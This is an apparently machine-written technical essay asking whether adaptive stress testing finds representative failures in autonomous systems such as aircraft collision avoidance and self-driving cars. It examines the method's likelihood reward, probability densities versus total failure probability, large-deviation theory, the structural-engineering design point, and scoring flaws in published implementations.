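# Does Adaptive Stress Testing Find Failures That Represent Real-World Risk?

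## What adaptive stress testing computes and what a representative failure would be

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for failures in systems that act over time in unpredictable environments, such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems, self-driving cars and ship autopilots. A tester runs the system in a simulator, where a search program controls random events such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and a pedestrian's steps. The program looks for the most probable sequence of these events that ends in a failure. It usually uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

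*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to test a prototype that tells pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars, and researchers have more recently applied it to ships. Each search produces a sequence of events in which the system fails, which engineers can replay. Whether engineers can learn anything from it about the failures that would happen in service depends on what the search computes.

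### The parts

The simulator contains a model of the environment and the system under test, which is the controller, software or model whose failures the tester wants to find. At each time step, the system under test observes its surroundings and acts. The environment then changes in response to that action and to a disturbance, which is a random input that the search may choose. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give the example of a car that approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian sets out to cross. The disturbances are the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. A path is one complete sequence of disturbances and the states that follow from it.

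The disturbance model assigns a probability to each possible disturbance. Engineers write it from expert judgement or fit it to data, and the two can differ a lot in quality. The aircraft tests used a statistical model fitted to a large body of radar data from the national airspace. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer used normal distributions for a version of the crosswalk problem and chose the variances themselves to reflect fairly small sensor noise. Adaptive stress testing uses the probabilities in the same way whether they come from judgement or data.

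The tester also decides what counts as a failure. For a car, it might be a collision or only a near miss, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) points out. For aircraft, the usual failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The last part is the search agent, which acts as the adversary. It picks a disturbance, observes the result, receives a reward and repeats this over many simulated runs. It needs no access to the internals of the system under test. The simulator only has to output how probable each disturbance was, whether a failure occurred, and how close the run came to one. Some simulators do not expose their current state. For these, the agent chooses seeds for the random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly, and replaying the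 same seeds reproduces a failure.

### The objective and the reward

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the goal as

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulator, $T$ is the step at which the run ends, and $E$ is the set of failure states. In words: among all the paths that end in failure, find the one whose step-by-step probabilities multiply to the largest number. That path is the most likely failure. (For a continuous disturbance such as wind speed, $p$ is a probability density, a probability per unit of the quantity, which becomes a probability only when summed over a region.)

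The formula assumes that each disturbance depends on earlier ones only through the current state.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the objective multiplies probabilities. Lee and colleagues bridge the two with a reward in three parts:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

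$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, zero or more. The miss distance $d$ is a tester-defined measure of how close the run came to failing, such as the distance between two aircraft at their closest approach. The logarithm is the likelihood term, which makes the reward higher for more probable disturbances.

Adding logarithms works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the likelihood terms along a path add up to the logarithm of that path's probability. The logarithm also rises whenever its argument rises. A failing path with a larger product therefore always has a larger sum, and since every failing path collects the same bonus, the bonus cannot disturb the order. (Lee and colleagues credit this step to the "convexity" of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, and all the step needs is that it increases.)

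The bonus and the miss distance keep safe paths from scoring highest. An uneventful run is typically much more probable than a failing one, so it would score better on likelihood alone. The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage. The 2015 version of the reward gave zero for a failure and minus infinity for a run that ended safely. That ranks the paths correctly, but it gives a learner no information about which safe runs were close calls.

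The reward has no term for how severe a failure is. Once the agent has found a failure, it only tries to make the path to that failure more probable.

### Why likelihood at all

Many older search methods use falsification, which looks for any disturbances that break a requirement, or for those that break it most badly, without weighting them by probability. But a sufficiently absurd environment can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver or controller could avoid. A search rewarded only for crashes can keep returning failures like this, which teach engineers little about their car. Weighting each path by its probability pushes the search toward failures that might plausibly happen.

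Koren and colleagues give two more reasons to search for the most likely failure. It may reveal a weakness that engineers can then address, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failing path. The bound does not limit how many other failing paths there are.

### Two gusts

Suppose an aircraft meets two gusts on its way down. Each gust is none (probability 0.6), mild (0.3) or strong (0.1), independently of the other. The landing fails if the second gust is strong and the first was at least mild. There are nine paths:

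| First gust | Second: none | Second: mild | Second: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Mild | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 (fails) |
| Strong | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 (fails) |

The most likely failure is a mild gust followed by a strong one, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A perfect AST search would return that path. The failure probability is the sum over all failing paths, 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04.

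Even in this example, a badly chosen reward can rank a safe landing above a crash. In natural logarithms, the best failing path scores about −3.51, and the calm path, with no gusts, scores −1.02. If the bonus for failure were zero and the penalty for a safe landing were 1, the calm path would total −2.02 and still outscore the failing path. The failing path scores higher only if the bonus and penalty add up to more than 2.48.

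Now consider only the landings that fail. Three quarters of them follow the mild-then-strong path and one quarter the strong-then-strong path. This is the failure distribution: the distribution of paths given that a failure occurs. AST looks for its highest point, or peak. (Statisticians call the highest point of a distribution its mode, which invites confusion with a failure mode, a group of failing paths that share a mechanism.)

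*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three different tasks. AST does the second. The simple way to estimate the probability is to run the simulator many times at random and count the failures. This is easy in the example with two gusts, where one landing in 25 fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) points out that random sampling may take billions of simulations when failures happen about once in a billion runs.

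The standard remedy is importance sampling, which samples failures more often than they really occur and then reweights them to recover the true probabilities. Suppose a tester draws each kind of gust a third of the time. Each path then turns up in one run out of nine, so failures turn up in two. Each failing run gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its sampled one, which is 0.27 for mild-then-strong and 0.09 for strong-then-strong. Averaging the weights over all runs gives 0.27/9 + 0.09/9 = 0.04, the true failure probability. AST doesn't compute this average. Its output of 0.03 is close to 0.04 because this problem has only two failing paths, but its objective doesn't guarantee that in general.

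### Four questions

"AST finds realistic failures" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be useless for another. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of simulated driving tests and similarly concludes that discovering failures and estimating operational risk require different forms of evidence.

The first question is whether the search finds the most likely failure. Anyone can check this in the table for two gusts, but there is no such table for dozens of steps and continuous disturbances. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that the likelihood term may also teach an agent to take only likely actions and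 never reach a failure. If the search finds nothing, either no failure was reachable or the search missed it. Researchers could test the search without a realistic simulator by running it on problems small enough to solve exactly or, failing that, by comparing it with other search methods given the same amount of computation.

Whether that failure represents the others depends on how probability is distributed across failures. Delecki and colleagues object that methods of this kind tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Descriptions of AST sometimes confuse the most likely failure path with the most likely failure mode. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that AST's objective is to find the most likely failure *modes*, but their formula selects one path.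 A mode made up of many moderately likely paths can easily have a higher total probability than the mode that contains the single most likely path. To find out whether AST's failure is representative, a tester has to sample many failures in proportion to their probability, group them by mechanism, and measure what share of the total failure probability belongs to the group AST found.

Whether a failure is representative also depends on how well the simulator's probabilities match the real world. In the gust example, suppose real gusts cluster, so that a strong gust is followed by another half the time. The strong-then-strong path now has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while mild-then-strong stays at 0.03. The total failure probability doubles to 0.08, and strong-then-strong becomes the more likely failure. A search using the original model would still return mild-then-strong, which is the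 most likely failure in that model but not in real wind. A modeller who knew about the dependence could fix this by letting the second gust depend on the first through the state. Finding such dependences requires measuring how often disturbances occur in the field, alone and in combination.

The simulator's physics can also make test results misleading. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system and its surroundings. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that low fidelity can create false confidence, when the simulator is more benign than reality and real failures never show up in it, or false alarms, when failures in the simulator do not recur outside it. Detecting either error requires tests against something other than the simulator.

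Together, these last two matters determine whether a failure is representative of real-world risk in the strict sense that its mechanism accounts for a large share of the failures that would occur in operation. The search does not have to find the exact peak, because a path some way below it with the same mechanism would serve just as well. But if the disturbance model is bad, even the exact peak might not represent any real-world risk.

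Representativeness alone does not determine whether a failure is important, because frequency is only one of several factors that affect importance.

### Frequent, severe, at fault, fixable

Frequency is an obvious criterion for a representative failure. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) argues that failures in conditions a system commonly meets often matter more in practice than artificial edge cases, since they are more likely to recur after deployment. However, the probability of one path only indirectly measures how often that kind of failure will happen.

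AST's standard reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. In the reliability terms that Sitorus and colleagues take from Rausand, a failure is the event in which something stops performing a required function, and its effects can range from slight to grave. Two aircraft that pass 490 feet apart at the same altitude and two that collide both count as an NMAC and earn the same bonus. If the near miss is slightly more probable, the search will return it rather than the collision.

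It also matters whether the car is to blame. The last-moment swerve counts as a failure of the car because it ends in a collision, but no better controller would have avoided it. The likelihood term screens out such cases only when they are improbable, and on a road where drivers swerve a lot, a blameless crash could well be the most likely failure. The natural test is to replay the same disturbances against a different controller and see whether it avoids the collision. The simulator may also be at fault. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a true defect of the driving system only if it recurs in all three of its simulators.

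Finally, whether a failure can be fixed may matter most to the engineers who receive the result, and its rarity is a poor guide to this. In the aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues describe one very rare failure that the developers were already working to remove, and another for which it was unclear whether any satisfactory fix existed. The method in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) searches for failures that are both likely and severe, and looks for low-cost repairs as a separate task.

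Fixes can also have drawbacks. In the gust example, a rule that aborts the landing whenever the first gust is mild or strong removes both failing paths, but it aborts 40 percent of landings to prevent failures in 4 percent. Whether that counts as a fix depends on how bad an aborted landing is, which the probabilities in the table don't measure.

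## Mathematical analysis: when the most likely failure stands for the others

Suppose a search has found the true most likely failure in a simulator whose probabilities are exactly right. Engineers can then use mathematics to work out much of what that one path implies about all the other ways the system can fail.

Koren and colleagues say that knowing the most likely failure gives "a bound on the likelihood of failures", but the bound applies only to each individual failure. Engineers deciding whether a system is safe enough need a bound on the total likelihood of failure.

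### One path and the total

In the example with two gusts, the failure probability of 0.04 already exceeded the 0.03 of the most likely failure. In general, if $N$ paths fail and the most likely of them has probability $p^*$, then

$$p^* \;\le\; P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; N p^*$$

The right-hand side is a ceiling, but $N$ is usually unknown and enormous. A simulator that offers ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps has $10^{50}$ paths. The left-hand side is a floor: the system fails at least as often as its most likely failure occurs. So the number that AST returns limits the failure probability from below, which is the less useful direction for a safety argument. (The floor also holds for any failing path, even if the search has missed the best one. The bound on single paths holds only if the search has found the peak.)

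The probability of a single failure path can be far smaller than the total probability of failure. Suppose a simulator flips a fair coin at each of 100 steps, and the system fails if at least 60 flips come up heads. Every path has probability $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, yet the system fails in 2.8 percent of runs. The likelihood term can't even rank the failures here, since they are all equally likely.

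Most AST problems have continuous disturbances, so the search maximises a probability density. Koren and colleagues write their objective as a probability, but in one of their examples, a cart that balances a pole while random forces push it, the reward uses the logarithm of a density. To bound the failure probability, an upper bound on the density must be multiplied by the volume of the failing region, which may be infinite.

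### Height and width

The probability of a failing region is the area under the density curve over that region, so it depends on the region's width as well as the curve's height. AST ranks failures only by height, so it can favor a narrow region with a high peak over a wide, lower region that is more probable.

In a simple example, a single disturbance has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system fails if the disturbance is between 3.00 and 3.01 or below −3.2.

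| Failing region | Highest density | Probability | Share of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, 3.00 to 3.01 | 0.00443 | 0.000044 | 6% |
| Tail, below −3.2 | 0.00238 | 0.000687 | 94% |

A perfect search returns 3.00, which is in the band. If engineers fixed the failures there, they would remove 6 percent of the failure probability and might believe they had dealt with the main problem. Searching for the thousand most likely failures instead of the single most likely one wouldn't help, because even the lowest density in the band, 0.0043 at 3.01, is higher than any density in the tail.

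Lipkis and Agogino (2023), who work in the field at NASA's Ames Research Center, raise this objection to AST in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. They argue that the density at one point does not reflect the shape of the group of failures around it, so it cannot account for the total probability of similar failures. They conclude that this density is not meaningful in either absolute or relative terms. Worse, readers can easily mistake it for a sign of exceptionally low risk.

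They are plainly right about the absolute value. A system that meets 50 independent standard normal disturbances in a run and fails whenever the first exceeds 3 will fail about once in 740 runs, a probability of 0.00135. The density of its most likely failure is $1.2 \times 10^{-22}$. Reporting that density as the "likelihood" of the worst case would make a fairly unreliable system sound as if it could never fail.

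The relative half of the objection seems too strong, because a ratio of densities does compare the probabilities of two equally small neighbourhoods. For example, a disturbance between 3.000 and 3.001 is about 1.9 times as probable as one between −3.201 and −3.200. But the ratio can't compare two groups of failures with different widths, which is the comparison engineers usually want. If the groups have similar shapes, the one with the higher peak has the higher probability.

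### Units and the number of steps

Densities also depend on how the tester chooses to measure things. If $y$ is a rescaled version of a disturbance $x$, its density is

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

A region keeps its probability under this change, but its density rises or falls to offset the change in its size. If the 50 disturbances above are winds in metres per second, rewriting them in centimetres per second divides the density of every path by $100^{50}$, or $10^{100}$, even though the winds are the same. The ranking of the paths also stays the same, because every density is divided by the same factor.

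Rescaling a disturbance in a way that stretches some values more than others can change which failure AST returns. In the earlier example with a band and a tail, the single disturbance could be the natural logarithm of a faulty sensor's multiplier, the factor by which the sensor inflates or deflates its reading. The failures then occur when the multiplier is between about 20.1 and 20.3, or below about 0.041. If the tester models the multiplier itself, the highest density in the tail is about 265 times the highest in the band, and AST returns a failure from the tail. If the tester models the reciprocal (the number by which the sensor divides), the highest density in the band is about 900 times the highest in the tail, and AST returns a failure from the band, as it does with the logarithm. The band holds 6 percent of the failure probability in all three cases.

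Paths of different lengths raise a similar problem. An AST run stops when the system fails, so some failing paths have more steps than others. If each step has one disturbance measured in metres, the density of a two-step path is per square metre and that of a three-step path is per cubic metre. Because the units differ, it is meaningless to ask which density is larger.

The choice of units then determines whether the AST reward favours early or late failures. Suppose a position sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. In metres, a step with no error has a density of 3.99, whose logarithm is +1.38. Each extra step of this kind raises the total reward, which favours later failures. In centimetres, the same step has a density of 0.0399, whose logarithm is −3.22, so each extra step lowers the total reward and earlier failures are favoured.

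Discrete probabilities don't have this defect, since the probability of a short failing path already includes everything that could have followed it. For densities, giving every path the same number of steps fixes the problem, because a change of units then shifts every score equally. Lipkis and Agogino do this when they combine several failures into one sampling scheme, by padding the shorter paths with random disturbances.

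### Rare events tend to take the least unlikely route

A large body of mathematics describes cases where the most likely failure does represent the others, although the peak has looked like a poor guide so far. Large-deviation theory studies how the probabilities of rare events shrink, and one of its central results is close to what AST needs.

Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory*, set it out for a system that would follow a predictable course but for small random pushes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the strength of the noise. The probability that the system stays close to some path $\phi$ is roughly

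$$P(\text{path near } \phi) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{S(\phi)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where the "action" $S(\phi)$ measures how hard the noise has to push to hold the system on that path. Because $\varepsilon$ is in the denominator, a small difference in action becomes a huge difference in probability as the noise weakens. Suppose one way of failing has an action of 1.0 and another has 1.1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the costlier route is 37 percent as probable as the cheaper one. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 0.0045 percent as probable. Widths still matter, but their effect changes much more slowly than the exponential, so in the end they lose.

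Let $\phi^*$ be the failing path with the smallest action, which is where the failure distribution peaks. Physicists call this path the instanton. Given that the system has failed, the probability that it stayed within any fixed small distance of $\phi^*$ approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

The example with the band and the tail obeys the theory too. Keep both failing regions where they are and shrink the standard deviation of the disturbance:

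| Standard deviation | Failure probability | Share in the band, where the peak is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6% |
| 1/2 | $1.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 60% |
| 1/3 | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ | 98.5% |

The peak does come to represent the other failures as the noise shrinks, but only once failures are extremely rare. When the noise has halved, the system fails about once in five billion runs, and 40 percent of its failures still come from the tail. The theory guarantees the result only in the limit, and we can't use it to tell how close a given system is to that limit. A system that fails once in a thousand runs may be far from it.

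Some physical evidence suggests that the limit can be close enough to be useful. In *Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons*, Dematteis, Grafke and colleagues (2019) used measurements from a 270-metre tank in Norway, where a machine made random waves with the statistics of a real sea. They selected every wave that rose above a high threshold at a probe 45 metres along the tank, which gave between 78 and 99 rogue waves in each of three sea states. They then traced each wave back towards the wavemaker and averaged the shapes. In all three sea states, the rogue waves closely resembled the single path that the theory predicted, and the scatter around the average was small where the waves built up. Water in a tank is an easier case than a self-driving car, though, because the experimenters set the randomness themselves and water has no software that switches abruptly from one behaviour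 to another.

Abrupt switching matters because the theory requires certain conditions for one point to dominate. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) lists them. The outcome has to vary smoothly with the disturbances, with no flat spots, so that the failures form one connected region. The noise must not have tails that are too heavy. The failing region has to lie entirely beyond a plane that touches it at the dominating point, and it must not become too thin there. The band and the tail break several of these conditions because they are two separate regions on opposite sides of zero, and the one with the peak is very thin.

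When the conditions do hold, the bound that Koren and colleagues wanted has a valid counterpart. The *total* failure probability is at most $e^{-I}$, where $I$ is the value of the theory's rate function at the dominating point. For independent standard normal disturbances, $I$ is half the sum of the squared disturbances at that point. In the system that fails when the first of 50 disturbances exceeds 3, the bound is $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011, about eight times the true probability of 0.00135.

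Few systems under test are likely to meet these conditions. Lipkis and Agogino expect the failing region in an AST problem to be irregular and possibly disconnected. A collision-avoidance system that changes its advice at fixed thresholds could easily produce such a region.

AST maximises probability density, whereas large-deviation theory minimises a cost that depends on more than the local density, as *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020) points out. The two criteria agree when disturbances are normally distributed, but not when they are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The uniform density is flat, so AST scores all failing paths of the same length equally, while the large-deviation cost still rises towards the extremes.

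Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, causes a different problem. Alqahtani and Grafke (2020), in *Instantons for rare events in heavy-tailed distributions*, show that the standard algorithms for computing the dominant path then fail to converge, even when the rare events themselves are unremarkable, and they fix this by rescaling the outcome of interest. The shape of the tails can also change which path is most likely. If a system fails when two gusts add up to 10, the most likely failure under normally distributed gusts is an even split of 5 and 5. Under the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, one gust of nearly 10 and one near zero has several times the probability density of an even split. A disturbance model with the wrong tails could therefore lead engineers to the wrong failure mechanism.

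### The design point

Structural engineers have worked for half a century with essentially the same thing AST looks for, the most likely failure. To study whether a beam of uncertain strength will carry an uncertain load, for example, they transform the uncertain quantities into independent standard normal variables and then look for the failing combination closest to the origin, which they call the design point. The standard normal density falls with distance from the origin, so the closest failure is also the most likely one. When AST searches over independent standard normal disturbances with a fixed number of steps, it is therefore using reinforcement learning to look for the design point.

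The distance from the origin to the design point, written $\beta$, gives a quick estimate of the failure probability. The first-order reliability method replaces the true boundary between safety and failure with a flat plane through the design point, which gives $P(\text{failure}) \approx \Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) describes this method and its second-order refinement as perhaps still the most important results on which engineers build modern design codes. Engineers have relied on the design point for decades with a lot at stake, which is a serious point in its favour.

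The standard normal convention also removes the arbitrariness of units. Whether the tester describes the faulty sensor by its multiplier, the reciprocal or the logarithm, the transformation gives the same normal variable and the same design point. Vořechovský notes a drawback: the design point may not be the densest failure in the original variables. The design point can also be unrepresentative even though it is consistent. In the example of the band and the tail, it is at 3.00, in the band, which holds 6 percent of the failure probability. The first-order estimate there is 0.00135, against a true value of 0.00073. The estimate is within a factor of two only by luck, since it replaces a thin band with an endless half-line and ignores the tail.

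Structural engineers know that the design point alone is not enough to estimate the probability of failure accurately. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (2020) connects their estimation methods to large-deviation theory and finds that the first-order estimate is not exact in general, even in the limit of very rare events. The second-order estimate, which also uses the curvature of the boundary at the design point, can be exact in that limit under suitable conditions. AST returns the location and density of the peak, but not the curvature needed for the second-order estimate.

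The design point also understates how severe failures are. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) observes that it lies on the boundary of the failing region, so it shows the most likely way to enter failure but little about what a typical failure looks like. In the simplest case, where failure means that one normal variable exceeds 3, the design point is at 3 and the average failure is at 3.28. This difference is small, but it grows when the harmful tail is heavier. The paper constructs two structures with the same failure probability, about 1 in 4,100, and shows that the one whose load has the heavier tail goes further into failure on average. For AST, this means that the most likely near mid-air collision will often be one that barely meets the definition.

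### Many disturbances at once

In low dimensions, the neighbourhood of the design point often holds a good part of the failure probability, as *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes. But an AST path may contain dozens or hundreds of disturbances, and Katafygiotis and Zuev challenge the significance of the design point for strongly nonlinear problems with many variables (*Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, 2008).

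With 50 independent standard normal disturbances, the squared length of the disturbance vector averages 50, one unit from each disturbance, and is rarely far from that. Nearly all runs therefore fall in a thin shell about 7 from the origin. Almost none fall near the origin, where the density is highest, because the volume there is so small. Vořechovský, drawing on Katafygiotis and Zuev, explains that most of the failure probability in such problems comes from regions of low density and large volume.

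In the earlier example, the system fails when the first of its 50 disturbances exceeds 3. Its most likely failure has a first disturbance of exactly 3 and 49 zeros, which gives a length of 3. Typical failures have a length of about 7.7 because the other 49 disturbances still fluctuate as usual, and their density is around a hundred billion times lower than that of the most likely failure. Practically no real failure looks like the one AST would return. Even ordinary runs are almost never that calm, since only about two in a hundred billion have a length below 3.

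The peak still names the right cause. All the failures share a large first disturbance, and the peak contains that and nothing else. If an engineer averaged many failures, the fluctuations would cancel and leave a first disturbance of 3.28 with zeros after it, very close to the peak. A single path can thus be a good portrait of a mechanism without resembling any individual failure. (Averaging may also explain part of the close match in the wave tank.)

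This happy result depends on the boundary being flat. Suppose the other 49 disturbances also matter, but only slightly: the system now fails when

$$x_1 + 0.02\,(x_2^2 + x_3^2 + \dots + x_{50}^2) > 3$$

The most likely failure hasn't moved. It is still a first disturbance of 3 followed by 49 zeros, with the same density as before. But the 49 small terms add up to about 1 in an ordinary run, so the system now fails about 2.4 percent of the time, almost 18 times as often. A typical failure has a first disturbance of only about 2.3. An engineer who looked at the peak would conclude that the system is safe as long as the first disturbance stays below 3, and would be wrong about most of its failures. (The second-order method, which takes account of the bend in the boundary, would estimate 3.1 percent, which is much closer than the first-order estimate of 0.135 percent.)

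Systems whose most likely failures have the same density can have very different failure probabilities. As an extreme case, suppose a system fails on *every* disturbance vector of length 3 or more. Its most likely failures have the same density as the peak in the last two examples, but it fails in practically every run. The failure probabilities of the three systems are therefore 0.135 percent, 2.4 percent and virtually 100 percent.

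High dimension alone doesn't make the design point useless. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, accept the thin-shell picture but find that the first-order method may still work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems. However, testers can't tell from the method itself how accurate its result is. Au and Beck (2003), in *Important sampling in high dimensions*, similarly find that testers can centre importance sampling on design points if they keep roughly the original spread around each one. In the flat example, that means centring the first disturbance at around 3 and leaving the other 49 unchanged. For the general nonlinear case, though, Katafygiotis and Zuev consider it practically impossible to choose a suitable fixed sampling distribution.

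### When the peak is informative

The tester controls some of the conditions under which the most likely failure represents the others. All paths should have the same number of steps, and the tester should fix the scale of the disturbances in advance (the standard normal convention is a reasonable choice). Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects differences in path length and the choice of scale.

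If a system's failures form several separate groups, the group with the highest peak holds the most probability only if its extra height outweighs any disadvantage in width. In the example with the band and the tail, the band is 1.9 times as high, but the tail is effectively about 29 times as wide, so the tail holds nearly 16 times as much probability. Groups of similar width can safely be ranked by their peaks. Rarity also favors the group with the highest peak, because differences in height grow exponentially as the noise gets weaker, but how rare failures must be varies from system to system.

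The peak represents the other failures in its group only if the disturbances that look irrelevant there are irrelevant together as well as individually. Engineers can check this with a modest number of extra runs, in which they make the disturbance that seems to cause the failure somewhat milder, redraw all the others from the disturbance model, and see whether the system still fails. When the first disturbance is set to 2.5, the system never fails in the flat example but fails more than 99 percent of the time in the curved one. The result in the curved example would show engineers that the other disturbances matter in combination.

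If a system passes this check, the peak probably represents the mechanism of the failures around it fairly well, though its density still doesn't measure how often they occur. The check can't detect a separate group of failures elsewhere, like the tail below −3.2. To find those, a tester has to sample failures from the whole space of disturbances.

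## How the likelihood term is scored, and whether the search reaches the most likely failure

All the mathematical results about the most likely failure assume that the search has found it. In practice, several published versions of AST maximise something other than probability, and their search algorithms often return paths much worse than the best one.

### Three scores

Lee and colleagues use the log-density, as the objective requires, and so does *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). The papers on the crosswalk problem mostly use a substitute based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance $a$ is from its average $\mu$, relative to how much it usually varies:

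$$M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the disturbance's components and the correlations between them. For a single quantity, $M$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several independent quantities, $M$ is found by squaring each one's number of standard deviations from its average, adding the squares, and taking the square root. For example, if a position reading is 3 standard deviations off and a velocity reading is 4 off, $M = 5$.

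If the disturbances are normally distributed, the log-density is a constant minus $M^2/2$, so the correct penalty is $M^2/2$. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* uses $\log(1+M)$ instead. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, use $M$ itself, which they describe as "related to the log probability". Both substitutes rank single disturbances correctly, because a larger $M$ always means a less likely disturbance. But a path's score is a sum over its steps, and with either substitute a less likely path can rank above a more likely one.

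Suppose two failing paths each have four steps. One has a disturbance of $M = 1$ at every step, and the other has a disturbance of $M = 4$ at one step and no disturbance at the other three.

| Path | Correct penalty, $M^2/2$ | Penalty $M$ | Penalty $\log(1+M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at $M = 1$ | 2 | 4 | 2.77 |
| One step at $M = 4$ | 8 | 4 | 1.61 |

The path with four small disturbances has about 400 times ($e^6$) the density of the other. A search that uses $M$ ranks the two paths equally, and one that uses $\log(1+M)$ ranks the less likely path higher.

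The substitutes also favour large errors that occur in the same step. If the errors of 3 and 4 standard deviations occur together, the penalty $M$ is 5. If they occur in different steps, it is 7, although the correct penalty is 12.5 in both cases. An engineer could easily investigate a sudden glitch in several sensors when a slow drift was the more likely cause of failure.

Each score implies its own disturbance model. Penalising $M$ is correct if the density of disturbances falls off as $e^{-M}$, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Penalising $\log(1+M)$ implies a density proportional to $1/(1+M)$, with tails so heavy that its integral is infinite unless the tester caps the size of the disturbances. As with the Cauchy gusts, heavier tails favour one large disturbance over several moderate ones.

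The Mahalanobis distance does have two advantages. It has no units, so the ranking no longer depends on whether the tester measures in metres or centimetres, and a step without any disturbance adds no penalty. The penalty $M^2/2$ would keep both advantages and rank normally distributed disturbances correctly. It would also make AST a search for what structural engineers call the design point.

Koren and colleagues recommend a step reward proportional to the log-probability, but they use plain $M$ in their crosswalk example. AST Toolbox, a public Python package for running these searches, also uses plain $M$. Its tutorial gives the penalty as $\log(1+\dots)$ in the text, but the code beside it uses $M$. The distance function in *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward* ends by taking the square root, so the package does not square $M$.

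AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.envs.ast_env* has a smaller flaw. The program computes the reward after the simulator has moved, and a crash always scores zero, so the last disturbance before a crash is not penalized, however unlikely it is. This probably has little effect at a crosswalk simulated in steps of a tenth of a second, but it could matter a lot in a simulator with long steps, where a single disturbance can cause the failure.

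### Discounts, distances and bonuses

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1, meaning no discount, so that the sum of rewards matches the likelihood of the path. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* used 0.99 for its deep reinforcement learning, and the AST Toolbox's example uses the same value. With that factor, a disturbance at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start.

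A discount therefore makes late disturbances look more likely than they are. Suppose one failure needs an early disturbance with a correct penalty of 2, and another needs a disturbance at step 100 with a correct penalty of 5. Discounting reduces the second penalty to about 1.85, so the search ranks the second failure above the first, even though its probability density is a twentieth of the first's.

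Distance heuristics are less harmful. The crosswalk papers penalize runs without a collision by a large fixed amount plus the miss distance, which is the final gap between car and pedestrian. Neither penalty applies to runs that end in a collision, so the ranking of failures doesn't change. A heuristic reward at every step, which Koren and colleagues also allow, can change the ranking. One safeguard is potential-based shaping, which *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021) lists among its methods. It rewards only the change in some measure of progress from one step to the next. Without a discount, these changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, so the ranking stays the same as long as every failure has the same final value.

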